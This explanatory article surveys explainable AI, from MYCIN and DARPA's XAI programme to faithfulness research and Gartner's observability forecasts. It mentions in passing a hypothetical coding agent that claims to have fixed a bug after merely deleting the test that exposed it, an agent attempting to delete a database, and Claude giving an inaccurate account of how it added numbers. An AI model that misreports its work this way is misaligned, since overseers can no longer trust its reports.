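# Explainable AI: the research field, the market, and its limits for AI agents

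## What is explainable AI meant to do?

Explainable AI (XAI) refers to research and products that aim to make an AI system's outputs or behaviour understandable to a particular audience. That audience may be the person affected by a decision, the employee who acts on it, the engineers who built the system or the officials who supervise it. Most of the field developed around machine learning, in which a computer fits a model to past examples instead of following rules written by a person. Such a model can be accurate even if no one who deals with it can say why it gave a particular answer.

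Suppose a bank uses a model of this kind to score loan applications, and it refuses one. The applicant wants to know what counted against her and what she would have to change to be approved next time. If the bank has her income wrong, she also wants grounds for an objection. The loan officer wants to know whether the model usually gets cases like this right or whether he should overrule it. The developer cares less about this applicant than about the pattern behind her refusal, which may come from a fault in the training data. A regulator would ask whether the bank treats some groups of applicants unlawfully and whether it gave the reasons it was required to give. A printout of the model's parameters might be exactly what the developer needs but would be useless to the applicant.

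*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), a set of slides for the US defence research agency DARPA, lists a typical user's questions, including why the system did one thing and not another, when it fails, when to trust it and how to correct an error. The stated goal was for users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" their AI systems. An explanation that leads the loan officer to trust a wrong refusal therefore fails this goal, however satisfied he is with it.

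### Models and explanations

A black-box model turns inputs into outputs in a way people cannot follow, because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. An interpretable model, such as a short decision tree or a score that adds and subtracts points, is simple enough for a person to read directly. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a finished model.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one output, and a global explanation covers the whole model. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) points out that logistic regression, a common statistical model, can supply both. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The weights describe how the model treats everyone, and multiplying them by one applicant's figures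 shows what moved her score. The applicant needs the local explanation, but a regulator needs the global one, because a thousand refusals that each look reasonable may still fall mostly on one group.

Researchers disagree about how simple a model must be to count as readable. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that people use "transparent" in several senses. Some mean that a person could work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, some that each part of the model has an intuitive meaning, and some that one can prove things about the training procedure, such as that it always arrives at the same solution. A linear model with thousands of inputs fails the first test, and may fail the second if its builders heavily processed the inputs. Even a readable weight can mislead. For example, the link between vaccination and flu risk may come out positive or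 negative depending on whether the model's inputs also include old age, infancy or immunodeficiency. Lipton concluded that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, and that a large one can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

The vocabulary is also unsettled. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) equates interpretability with explainability, and *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses the two words interchangeably. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) notes that this is common, but defines interpretability as a person's ability to understand the cause of a decision and explainability as the techniques that make it understandable, such as LIME and SHAP. Rudin's argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018)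 depends on the difference. She wants people to stop explaining black boxes where the stakes are high and build interpretable models instead. A product sold as "explainable" may therefore be a model that a person can understand directly, or a black box with a second program meant to explain it.

### Several aims under one word

Supporters of XAI expect it to justify trust, help developers find faults, let people contest decisions, expose bias, and satisfy legal duties such as those under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act and the EU's data protection regulation. Lipton argues that these are different goals, and that a paper makes no definite claim when it calls a model "interpretable" without choosing among them.

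He points out that trust alone can mean different things. If it means confidence that a model performs well, then a good accuracy test is enough and interpretability adds nothing. If it means willingness to hand over control, then it also matters which mistakes the model makes, not just how many. Handing control to a model that errs only where people also err adds no new mistakes, but a model that errs on cases people find easy still needs a supervisor, even if it is more accurate than they are on average.

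Developers have a different problem, which is that a model can do well on an accuracy test and still be unsafe to use. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma than for others. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had treated patients with asthma more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, these patients would have received less of it, and the pattern would no longer have held. Testing the model's accuracy on held-out records from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem, since those records contain the same pattern, so someone had to examine what the model relied on.

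Bias is another reason to look beyond accuracy, since an accurate model may still discriminate by race. Lipton argues that for people to contest a decision, the explanation must also rest on claims that could be false, and there must be a way to challenge those claims and change the outcome. For example, an applicant could disprove the claim that her debts exceed half her income, but she couldn't use a list of internal weights to challenge the decision. In 2016, Lipton found that little published work on interpretability addressed contesting decisions.

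He suggests that these demands all reflect a gap between what training optimises and what matters in use. Developers train and test most models on predictive performance alone. An employer who automates hiring also cares about ethics and legality, but nobody knows how to write these as a simple formula. People then use "interpretability" to mean whatever the training objective leaves out, which would explain why the word covers so much.

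The aims of explainable AI can also conflict. The credit-scoring company FICO cited interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression. But borrowers who know the factors behind their scores can ask for higher credit limits while spending the same, which improves their debt ratio without changing their ability to repay. Openness that helps applicants can therefore make the score less useful to lenders. Phillips and colleagues add that explanations may reveal proprietary details, especially when someone collects many of them. Lipton also worried that insisting on transparent models might sacrifice predictive power that patients need, though Phillips and colleagues report that Rudin denies that accuracy and interpretability must trade off.

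### Why this rather than that?

Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another, and complained that most XAI researchers relied on their own intuitions about what a good explanation is. The finding he stressed most is that explanations are contrastive. People ask "Why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened (the fact) and Q is what they had expected or had in mind (the foil). They seldom want all the causes of an event.

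People often leave the alternative, Q, unsaid. His example is the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the alternative was leaving the door closed, but not if the questioner wondered why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, because being hot would explain either action.

A contrast can also make a decision easier to explain. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of arthropods by their legs, eyes, wings and stingers. To explain why it labelled a picture as a spider and not a beetle, the program only has to say that the animal has eight legs and a beetle has six. A full explanation of "spider" would have to go through every feature. When the bank's applicant asks "Why did you refuse me?", she could mean "rather than approve me", "when you approved my neighbour" or "when you approved me last year", and each has its own answer.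 A counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to differ for the output to be different, usually addresses the comparison with approval, not the one with her neighbour.

In practice, it can be hard to identify the foil, the alternative that the person asking has in mind. Software can ask for it or guess, but Miller concedes that asking may not always be feasible. Reading every question as "why P rather than not P?" doesn't solve the problem, because the answer is then once again the complete list of causes. Miller also cites the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, who think that not all why-questions imply a contrast and that people also ask plain questions out of curiosity about how a fact came about.

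Miller also finds that people pick one or two causes out of many, and that biases affect which ones they pick. They find statistics unsatisfying without a cause to explain them. They explain things as part of a conversation, fitting the explanation to what they believe the listener already knows. Miller concludes that showing someone a chain of causes does not by itself explain anything to them. Nearly all the evidence comes from people explaining things to people, so applying it to software is partly a bet. Miller's argument for it is that people give machines human-like traits and will expect the same kind of explanation from them.

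### Explanations that convince and are false

Anyone who picks a few causes to suit a listener can pick the wrong ones. Miller notes that if the purpose is to win trust, a convincing but less likely explanation might even work better than a true one. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls trying to make AI explanations convincing an ethical issue.

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it refused her a loan because of her debts, when its model had relied on her postcode. The explanation is plausible because the debts are real and a respectable reason for refusal, but it is not faithful, so she would be refused again even after paying them off.

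Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how Claude, the company's large language model, adds 36 and 59. A large language model is a system trained on text that produces its answers word by word. The researchers found two parallel paths in Claude's internal computations, one that estimated the rough size of the answer and one that determined its last digit exactly. Together these produced 95. But when someone asks Claude how it got the answer, it describes carrying a 1 from the units column, the method taught in schools, which is a valid way to add but not what the model did. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing them. The researchers' method captures only a fraction of the computation and may introduce artefacts.

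Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. They write that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful to that reasoning may be the worst case. The judge can't detect the problem by reading the explanation more carefully, because checking it requires understanding the model well enough not to need the explanation.

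Better decisions by users don't show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights words in a text as its reasons. It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would do better at their task, but they would learn nothing true about how the system works. Because every explanation simplifies, Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to measure how faithful a method is instead of passing or failing it. Faithfulness is still hard to measure. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the available tests rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary with the task and the model.

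### The four NIST principles

In NIST IR 8312, a September 2021 report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Phillips and colleagues propose four principles for systems that are meant to be explainable. They acknowledge that not every AI system needs to be.

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or its processes.
- Meaningful: the intended audience can understand the explanations.
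- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output, or the system's process.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions that its designers intended, and only when it reaches sufficient confidence in its output.

The principle called "explanation" sets no standard of quality. A bank could meet it by sending every refused applicant a false and unreadable letter, so the report needs the other principles. Explanation accuracy is close to what Jacovi and Goldberg call faithfulness, and the report distinguishes it from decision accuracy. Claude, for example, gave a wrong explanation for a correct sum. A model could also refuse a good borrower by mistake and explain the refusal accurately.

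The example for knowledge limits is a program that identifies birds. If it is given a picture of an apple, it should report that it found no bird, and if the picture is of a blurred bird, it should report that the image is too poor to identify the species. A lending model should likewise pass a case to a person when the applicant is unlike anyone in its training data.

Making an explanation meaningful can conflict with making it accurate. "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" omits the weather service's reasons for the warning, which helps people act faster. An equally brief explanation would not help someone whose bank has just refused them a loan. Phillips and colleagues say the right balance depends on the audience and the purpose, and they set no threshold for any of the principles. Researchers were still developing measures of explanation accuracy when the report came out.

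### AI agents

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing actions and observing their results, rather than producing a single output such as a refusal, a label or a sum. In the agents that Zhu and colleagues describe, a large language model does the reasoning, and the software around it provides memory, access to tools and a loop that returns the result of each action to the model. "Agentic AI" now refers to systems built from one or more such agents.

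Coding is a common use of AI agents. A programmer might ask an agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code to fix a bug in a large program. The agent searches the project's files, looks up outside documentation, makes a plan, edits several files and runs the code. If the run fails, it tries something else. Afterwards, the programmer may want to know why the agent changed one file rather than another, or why it dropped its first plan.

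## How did explainable AI become a research programme?

Programs that explained their own conclusions existed decades before the term "explainable AI". Much AI research in the 1970s went into expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists. The standard example is MYCIN, built at Stanford University to help doctors identify the bacteria causing an infection and choose a drug. One of its rules uses the gram stain, a laboratory test that sorts bacteria into two broad groups. If an organism is gram-negative and round, the rule gives a strength of 0.8 to the conclusion that it is *Neisseria*.

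### Explaining by replaying the rules

MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism. It looked for rules that could achieve the goal, then treated the conditions of those rules as new goals, which it pursued by trying further rules or asking the doctor. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces part of a session in which the program asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. The program replies that it has already established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. It then displays the rule it is trying to apply: if the infection did not start in hospital, there is strong evidence that the organism belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae.

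If the doctor types WHY a second time, the program moves up a level and explains that knowing the family would help to identify the organism. Typing HOW moves down a level. If she types HOW about the organism's use of oxygen, the program cites the rule it used to determine this. If she asks about the gram stain, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question she answered.

MYCIN could explain its reasoning because it recorded every goal, the rules it had tried for each one, and why any rule had failed. It could also explain why it had not reached a particular conclusion, by showing what had blocked the rules leading to it. Putting the rules into English was easy because the programmers had built them all from 60 basic components and written a template for each component. An explanation was mostly a printout of the rules that had run, so it faithfully showed how MYCIN had reached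 its conclusion.

According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by MYCIN's builders, the group's work on explanation began unplanned, with a debugging command that Edward Shortliffe had added to display the current rule in LISP code. At their weekly meetings, the researchers realised that showing the rule in English would partly justify the program's questions to a doctor. Randall Davis later turned the command into WHY and added HOW. Almost ten years after this work began, the group surveyed 200 physicians and found that good explanations were the physicians' most important requirement for such a program.

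MYCIN could replay its rules but not explain why they were correct, because it lacked what its builders called "support knowledge". In the session above, the doctor learns that the place of infection helps to narrow down the family, but not why hospital infections tend to involve different bacteria. An experienced doctor may already know the reason, but a student would need it explained. The builders also found that some simple questions could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew and had already asked. MYCIN treated each question on its own, so it sometimes answered a question the user hadn't meant.

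### Why learned models lost this ability

Expert systems were expensive to build and handled the variety of real cases poorly. Researchers had more success with machine learning, in which the model forms its own internal representation of the data. Gunning wrote in DARPA's 2016 call for proposals that the problem of explaining AI was therefore partly a result of AI's success.

A programmer can also record the steps a neural network goes through, but these are additions and multiplications of numbers. *Explainable AI*, an overview by the engineering association IEEE, notes that the logic of a decision is spread over millions or billions of parameters that do not correspond to readable concepts. A printout of the steps would be complete and faithful, but a doctor could not use it. Someone has to translate the numbers into terms she understands, and the translation can be wrong in a way that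 a printout of MYCIN's rules could not be.

### Where the name came from

*An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) uses the term "Explainable AI (XAI)". The paper is about Full Spectrum Command, a computer game that trained US Army captains to lead an infantry company. The player planned a mission for about 120 simulated soldiers, watched them carry it out and then reviewed what had happened.

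Developers had written the soldiers' tasks by hand, and none of the soldiers' behaviour was learned from data. The software split each order into smaller ones. An order to clear a building became one task to secure the perimeter and another to assault the building. The assault was then divided by floor and by room, until individual soldiers received orders to move. By that point a trainee might no longer see how the soldiers' behaviour followed from his plan. The designers worried that trainees would think their orders made no difference, or would blame the AI for their own mistakes.

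During the review, the player could click on a soldier and choose from five questions about his platoon's mission, progress, organisation, number of soldiers and remaining ammunition. The software found the answers in a log of thousands of events and inserted them into ready-made sentences, such as "2nd platoon's clear building task is active."

None of the five is a "why" question. Van Lent and colleagues acknowledge that the system could not tell a trainee why he should secure the perimeter before the assault, because the developers had stored the order of the steps but not the reason for it. MYCIN's stored knowledge also left out such reasons.

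Early versions also explained what smaller units were doing. The developers removed these explanations, partly to keep captains focused on their platoons and partly because the explanations exposed faulty behaviour that did not match Army doctrine. There is also no evidence that the remaining explanations helped anyone. When the Army evaluated the game in 2003, 60% of the soldiers thought it had high training value, but the results did not cover the explanation system.

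Word Spy, a dictionary of new words, lists this paper as the earliest use of "XAI". There may be older examples, but the term was in use at least twelve years before DARPA's call for proposals, which cites the paper. Van Lent's institute at the University of Southern California kept using the term, for example in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Training and Tutoring* (Lane, Core and colleagues), which also concerns simulated characters that answer questions about their actions. In this early work, XAI meant using a log to explain what an agent had done over a whole mission. Explaining a single prediction of a learned model came later.

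### DARPA's plan

DARPA formulated its XAI programme in 2015, spent a year consulting researchers and published the call in August 2016. Work began in May 2017 and ended in 2021. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha (2019) write that the agency preferred "explainable" to "interpretable" or "transparent" because it wanted to draw on research into how people explain things. They define an explainable system as one that can give the reasons for its outputs, describe its own strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in future.

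DARPA meant the programme for end users, people who rely on a system's output to do their work. This group includes the loan officer from the bank example but not the applicant he refuses. DARPA had military users in mind and chose two kinds of problem to represent their work.

In data analysis, a model searches a large collection of video, images and text for events of interest, such as two trucks being loaded. An intelligence analyst then decides which findings to pursue and which are false alarms, and mostly needs explanations of single outputs. In autonomy, a simulated vehicle such as a drone learns by reinforcement learning, trying actions and receiving rewards for good results. Its operator reviews a mission afterwards and decides which tasks to give it next, so the operator needs to understand a whole course of action.

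In his slides for applicants, Gunning expected to fund 8 to 12 development teams, at $800,000 to $2 million a year each. DARPA selected eleven. Five worked only on data analysis, three only on autonomy and three on both. Each had to build an explainable model and an interface to present the explanations. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation, and the US Naval Research Laboratory ran the evaluation.

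### Three technical strategies

The call suggested three ways to make learned models explainable, and left applicants free to combine them or propose something else.

One approach was to train interpretable models, such as the Bayesian rule list, a short series of if-then rules learned from data. As in MYCIN, the rule a person reads is also the rule that produces the answer. A team led by the University of Texas at Dallas worked on a family of models that includes decision trees and used it to recognise activities in cooking videos.

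In another strategy, which DARPA called deep explanation, researchers keep the neural network but change its design or training to make its internal features easier to explain. Raytheon BBN's team matched individual units inside a network to concepts, so its system could report that an object was a bicycle because it had two wheels and handlebars. DARPA also proposed training a second network to write explanations, as other networks write picture captions, without working out what the first network's features mean. That is riskier, because the second network could learn to produce sentences that sound right even when they don't match what the first one did.

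Model induction treats the original model as a black box. The researcher varies the inputs, observes how the outputs change and fits a simpler model that behaves in roughly the same way. DARPA's call used LIME as its example, a method that appeared in 2016 while the agency was preparing the programme. Charles River Analytics, another of the teams, also looked inside the network. It identified where the network represented concepts that people use, added or removed them, and built a causal model of the effects. Much of induction's appeal is that it can work with almost any model. But the simpler model is an approximation, and it may give the same answers as the original for different reasons.

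Some teams don't fit these categories. The Rutgers University team explained a model by selecting the few training examples that would best teach a person what the model had inferred. Several of the autonomy teams developed methods specifically for reinforcement learning.

### The assumed trade-off

DARPA wanted a range of methods because it believed developers had to choose between accuracy and explainability. The call refers to an "inherent tension" between the two. It describes deep learning as often the most accurate and least explainable approach, and decision trees as the most explainable but less accurate. A much-copied chart shows this trade-off as a downward slope. DARPA hoped to move the whole slope outwards, so that developers would get more explainability at each level of accuracy.

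Both the slides and the 2019 article label the chart "notional", meaning that it illustrates an idea rather than plotting measurements. To plot real data, researchers would have to run all the methods on the same tasks and agree on a scale for explainability. No such scale existed, and Lipton had already questioned whether decision trees are always easier to follow than other models. Rudin then disputed the trade-off itself. The programme's managers later defended the assumption as consistent with research results at the time.

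### How DARPA planned to measure success

Gunning and Aha argue that only experiments with people can show whether an explanation works. In the first phase, the teams were to compare four conditions, in which people did a task using the new system with its explanations, without them, or with only part of them, or using a conventional system that gave no explanations. Comparing the new system with and without explanations isolates their effect, and comparing it with the conventional system shows whether making the model explainable has reduced its accuracy.

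The call listed five things to measure: users' satisfaction, their understanding of the system, their performance on the task, whether they trusted it appropriately, and whether they could correct its errors. None directly tested faithfulness. A false but convincing explanation could score well on satisfaction, though it would probably do worse on understanding, since that included predicting what the system would do next.

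### What the programme achieved

*DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (2021), a retrospective in *Applied AI Letters*, gives the fullest account of the results. Gunning, Vorm and their colleagues wrote it after managing, evaluating or providing technical support for the programme, so it is an insiders' assessment, but it openly reports what did not go to plan.

DARPA had planned to test all the teams on common problems in the second phase, which was 30 of the programme's 48 months. It dropped the plan because the organisers decided they would learn more from trying many approaches in many fields. That may have been sensible for exploratory research, but it meant the programme could not show which of the three strategies works best, since differences between the teams' results might come from the tasks, the users or the explanations.

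Vorm's group at the Naval Research Laboratory developed a scoring system for the user studies. Its criteria included each study's task, participants, hypothesis, data collection and analysis. A high score therefore meant that a team had tested its explanations properly, not that the explanations were good.

DARPA's most ambitious request to the psychology team was for a computational model of explanation, a program that would predict how well a given explanation would work. Developers could have used it to improve their explanations without recruiting new participants each time. The team did not manage to build one, and Gunning and colleagues describe the goal as "a bridge too far". The team did produce a large literature review and a descriptive model of how explanation works. In that model, an explanation changes the user's mental picture of the system, which affects how well the user performs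 and how much they trust the system. Evaluators could use the model to decide what to measure, but not to predict the results.

About 12,700 people took part in the user studies. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiment, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 worked on their own, for example through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. These are large numbers for this kind of research, but they don't show how often the explanations helped. Most people on such websites are not intelligence analysts or drone operators, so their results may not apply to the users DARPA had in mind.

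Some results were encouraging. Researchers at Rutgers found that their examples helped people judge when to trust a model's predictions about familiar kinds of image. A system built at the University of California, Berkeley, could take advice from its users, and this increased their trust more than explanations alone did, although DARPA wanted trust to be appropriate, not just greater.

The retrospective also qualifies the trade-off that DARPA had started from. It reports evidence that making a system explainable can improve its performance, and suggests that training a model to give explanations gives it extra information. For example, a network that must name the wheels and handlebars as well as the bicycle learns more from each picture than one that only has to name the bicycle. The retrospective adds that explainability may not always improve performance, and that researchers still have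 to find out when it does.

They conclude that there is no universal solution. A doctor would explain the same diagnosis differently to a colleague, a patient and a review board, but software was still far from being able to adapt to its audience in this way. Measuring whether an explanation works also remained difficult.

### How much credit DARPA deserves

The name and basic ideas of explainable AI predate DARPA's programme. DARPA's call cites MYCIN, van Lent's game, Bayesian rule lists and LIME as earlier work. Gunning and colleagues claim that the programme stimulated research both inside and outside it, and IEEE dates the field's current shape to the period after 2016. This timing is consistent with their claim but doesn't show how much DARPA contributed, because deep learning was also spreading quickly in those years. Gunning and Aha themselves link the growth of explainability research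 to the increasing use of opaque models.

The programme has a stronger claim to credit for its methods. It paired machine-learning researchers with specialists in psychology and in how people use computers, and required them all to test their explanations on people. It also collected the teams' software and papers in a public toolkit. The wider field did not adopt the same standard. MIT Lincoln Laboratory later reviewed more than 18,000 papers on explainable AI and reported that researchers often do not test their methods on people.

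## How did explainable AI become a technology trend and a market?

In February 2019, less than halfway through DARPA's programme, the US technology research and advisory company Gartner (2019) included explainable AI in a list for software buyers. It was fourth on the list of ten data and analytics trends that Gartner thought could disrupt businesses over the next three to five years. Gartner reasoned that companies were using models to assist or replace people in making decisions and sometimes had to justify the results, but that most advanced models were black boxes that could not provide the reasons.

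Gartner advised managers to make their models more explainable "to build trust with users and stakeholders". DARPA had argued much the same, but its aim was appropriate trust. An explanation that exposes a bad model serves DARPA's aim, but a company trying to win customers may see it as a setback.

### What a Hype Cycle is

In August 2020, Gartner (2020) included explainable AI in its Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies, a chart of 30 technologies and trends selected from more than 1,700. A Hype Cycle shows how expectations of new technologies rise, collapse and partly recover. Jackie Fenn, a Gartner analyst, introduced the idea in 1995, and the company has since produced more than a hundred versions for different fields.

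Each technology is a dot on the same curve, which Gartner divides into five phases:

- Innovation Trigger: early demonstrations attract publicity, though there is often nothing to buy yet.
- Peak of Inflated Expectations: a few successes become well known, often alongside many failures.
- Trough of Disillusionment: interest fades as trials disappoint, and some suppliers go out of business.
- Slope of Enlightenment: companies start to understand what the technology is good for, and more of them pay for trials.
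- Plateau of Productivity: mainstream use takes off.

The vertical axis shows expectations and the horizontal axis shows time. Expectations can't be measured directly, so Gartner's analysts weigh market forecasts, supplier briefings, conversations with clients, press coverage and search statistics before deciding where to place a dot. Each dot usually has its own analyst, who must defend its position to colleagues, and dozens of people may argue over one chart. This helps restrain analysts who have spent years on a technology and overestimate its progress, but the result is still a negotiated opinion. Gartner describes the Hype Cycle as an objective map on the web page for *Hype Cycle for Trends Beyond Technology, 2024* (2024), but cautions in a notice at the bottom that its publications are opinions that "should not be construed as statements of fact".

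Researchers have also questioned the curve itself. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched Gartner's technology databases for evidence of hype cycles and found inconsistencies with the company's reports. They suggested that researchers could study peaks, disappointments and recoveries without necessarily using Gartner's model. The charts may also influence the trends they describe. Investors, suppliers and buyers follow them, so a prominent position may bring a field money and customers it would not otherwise have had.

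CIO Dive (2020), a trade publication, reported that explainable AI was moving through the Peak of Inflated Expectations in Gartner's Hype Cycle and would reach the last phase in five to ten years. Wright (2020), in *Explainable AI leads AI charge in Hype Cycle*, wrote that it had largely conquered the peak. Both treated this as good news, although Gartner describes a technology at the peak as having attracted more hype than proof. CIO Dive also quoted Toby Cappello of IBM, which was selling explainability tools, calling explainability a "must-have".

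### From explainability to governance

If the 2020 estimate was right, explainable AI should reach mainstream use between 2025 and 2030. Its progress is hard to track on Gartner's later AI charts because the company's public accounts of them mostly feature broader terms. The 2020 announcement grouped explainable AI with "responsible AI" and several security and privacy technologies under the heading "algorithmic trust". A year later, Gartner (2021) named responsible AI as one of four trends driving the field.

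Gartner's 2023 chart for artificial intelligence had entries for responsible AI and for "AI trust, risk and security management", or AI TRiSM, but none for explainable AI alone. *Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence, 2023* (Jaffri, 2023) lists three entries that Gartner had dropped since the previous edition, and explainable AI is not among them, so it was probably not on the 2022 AI chart either. *What's New in Artificial Intelligence from the 2023 Gartner Hype Cycle* (Perri, 2023) describes AI TRiSM as a way to ensure governance, fairness, reliability, robustness and data protection, among other things. Explaining a model's outputs had become one task within this much larger programme.

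Other analysts still treated explainable AI as a trend in its own right. According to Forrester's *Explainability Is Necessary For AI's Success*, it was one of the top ten emerging technologies of 2023. Forrester and its competitor Gartner were compiling different kinds of list, so the difference is little evidence of how much companies were using the technology.

By 2025, attention had moved to agents. Gartner (2025) placed both AI agents and AI TRiSM at the Peak of Inflated Expectations, and called agents one of the two fastest-advancing technologies on that year's AI chart. Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* again puts agentic AI at the peak, and reports that 17% of surveyed organisations had deployed agents while more than 60% expected to within two years.

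Gartner also produced its first Hype Cycle for AI governance in 2026. Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner's 2026 AI Governance Hype Cycle and What CISOs Must Change* (2026) cites a Gartner survey in which 34% of organisations had well-defined rules for managing AI risks but only partly followed them.

An October 2026 account of the year's AI Hype Cycle doesn't mention explainable AI. In it, Gartner (2026) argues that the main question is no longer whether a company can build with AI but whether it can account for what its AI does and costs. Gartner gives a prominent place to observability, which means collecting and analysing records from a running system to monitor its behaviour and diagnose faults. Ordinary monitoring software detects crashes and slowdowns. AI observability should also catch plausible but wrong answers and failures that produce no error message. For example, a coding agent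 might report that it had fixed a bug when it had only removed the test that revealed it.

Gartner calls the market for these tools immature and fragmented, with many suppliers covering only one layer of a system. It also expects companies to cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or inadequate risk controls.

### How the meaning widened

Gartner (2026) was still using the older term in March 2026, when it predicted that the growing importance of explainable AI would drive investments in observability for large language models to 50% of generative-AI deployments by 2028, up from 15%. Generative AI means systems that produce text, images or other content. A share of deployments is not a sum of money, so the forecast probably means that half of all deployments would include some investment in observability. Either way, the forecast is about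 observability, and explainable AI is the reason given for investing in it.

Six weeks later, Gartner (2026) expected 40% of organisations deploying AI to have dedicated observability tools by 2028. This is a share of organisations, while the earlier figure was a share of deployments. The two are compatible because one organisation can have many deployments. Neither announcement includes a calculation, so readers can't judge how Gartner arrived at the numbers.

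Gartner's descriptions of explainable AI show how the term's meaning changed over the years. In 2019, its example was software that automatically writes an explanation of a model, covering the model's accuracy, attributes, statistics and features. For the bank's lending model, this might be a paragraph on how often the model is right and which facts about applicants it relies on most. This is a global explanation, so it might not help the refused applicant.

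Seldon, which sells software for running models, quotes Gartner's 2023 definition of explainable AI as capabilities that produce "details or reasons that clarify a model's functioning for a specific audience". Gartner's March 2026 definition also mentions the audience, and covers describing a model, highlighting its strengths and weaknesses, predicting its likely behaviour and identifying possible biases. The definition is still about a model, even though the announcement concerns generative AI. Much of it resembles what Gunning and Aha had wanted from DARPA's systems.

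Gartner's advice to buyers widens the meaning of explainable AI. It recommends "XAI tracing" for every high-impact use of generative AI, to document the model's reasoning steps and the source data behind each output. If a loan officer asks a language model to read an applicant's file and recommend a decision, the trace could include the documents the model received, the reasoning it wrote and its recommendation. The software makes this record of a single output while the model is working, and no one has to analyse the model's internal computations or fit a simpler model to its behaviour.

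These records can be useful without being explanations in the older sense. If the applicant's latest payslip is missing from the trace, the loan officer has found a likely cause of a bad recommendation, though the model may also have ignored a payslip that does appear there. The written reasoning is less reliable evidence, since a model can describe a method it did not use, as Claude did with its sum. Gartner wants the tracing to be "verifiable" but does not explain how a company should check that the recorded steps produced the answer.

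Gartner analyst Pankaj Prasad says explainable AI products show why a model responded in a certain way, while observability products validate how it generated the response and whether people can rely on it. This distinction is hard to maintain if explainable AI also includes recorded reasoning steps, because either kind of product could produce a log of those steps.

### What the companies sold

Large software companies began offering explanation tools around the time of Gartner's 2019 list. IBM released AI Explainability 360, a free collection of methods, that August. Its demonstration used a lending model and gave each person involved a different explanation. The developer received general rules, the loan officer saw similar past applicants, and the customer learned which changes to her application would have altered the result.

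Microsoft's InterpretML, also free and from 2019, contains post hoc methods for black boxes as well as the interpretable models that Rudin recommends using instead.

Google and Amazon offered explanation mainly as a feature of their paid cloud services. In November 2019, Google introduced a service called Explainable AI, which used feature attribution to score how much each input contributed to a given output. Google cautioned that these scores reflect the patterns a model has found in its data and may not show how things are related in the world. For example, a high score for a loan applicant's postcode would show that the model used it, but not that moving house would make her more likely to repay. In 2021, Google made the service part of Vertex AI, its general platform for building models.

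Amazon's SageMaker Clarify followed in December 2020, combining feature attribution with tests for bias. It could also monitor a model in use and alert the developers when the attributions shifted, for example if the lending model began to rely more on age and less on income. Most of the output from this monitoring goes to engineers who don't deal with individual applicants.

IBM's commercial tools moved in the same direction in 2023, when the company launched watsonx.governance, which combines explanations with monitoring and record-keeping. IBM's *What is explainable AI?* describes tracking a model's deployment status, fairness, quality and drift (changes over time in its data or performance) as essential to using AI on a large scale. A drift alert can show that the lending model has become less accurate since last year, but it doesn't explain why the model refused a particular loan.

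Gartner's categories encouraged this combination. Arthur, which sells monitoring software, reports that Gartner's 2023 guide to the AI TRiSM market listed it under "Explainability/Model Monitoring". The guide treated the two as one category, alongside privacy, the management of models in operation, and application security. The pairing is practical because both kinds of software need access to a model's inputs and outputs. It probably makes commercial sense too. A bank may need explanations only when someone complains or an inspector visits, but it can use monitoring every day, which makes a subscription easier to justify.

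Fiddler, an American company founded in 2018, shows how the sales pitch changed. Investors funded it in 2021 as an explainable-AI company. In January 2026, it raised money to build a "control plane" for AI agents, an engineering term for the part of a system that directs and limits the rest. A control plane might record an agent's tool calls, check them against company rules and block some. It can block an attempt to delete a database without explaining why the agent tried.

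### How large is the market?

Market-research firms estimate that the explainable-AI market was worth between about $8.8 billion and $11.5 billion in 2025. The highest estimate is around 30% above the lowest even though the year is over, which suggests that the firms are counting different things or estimating where they have no sales figures.

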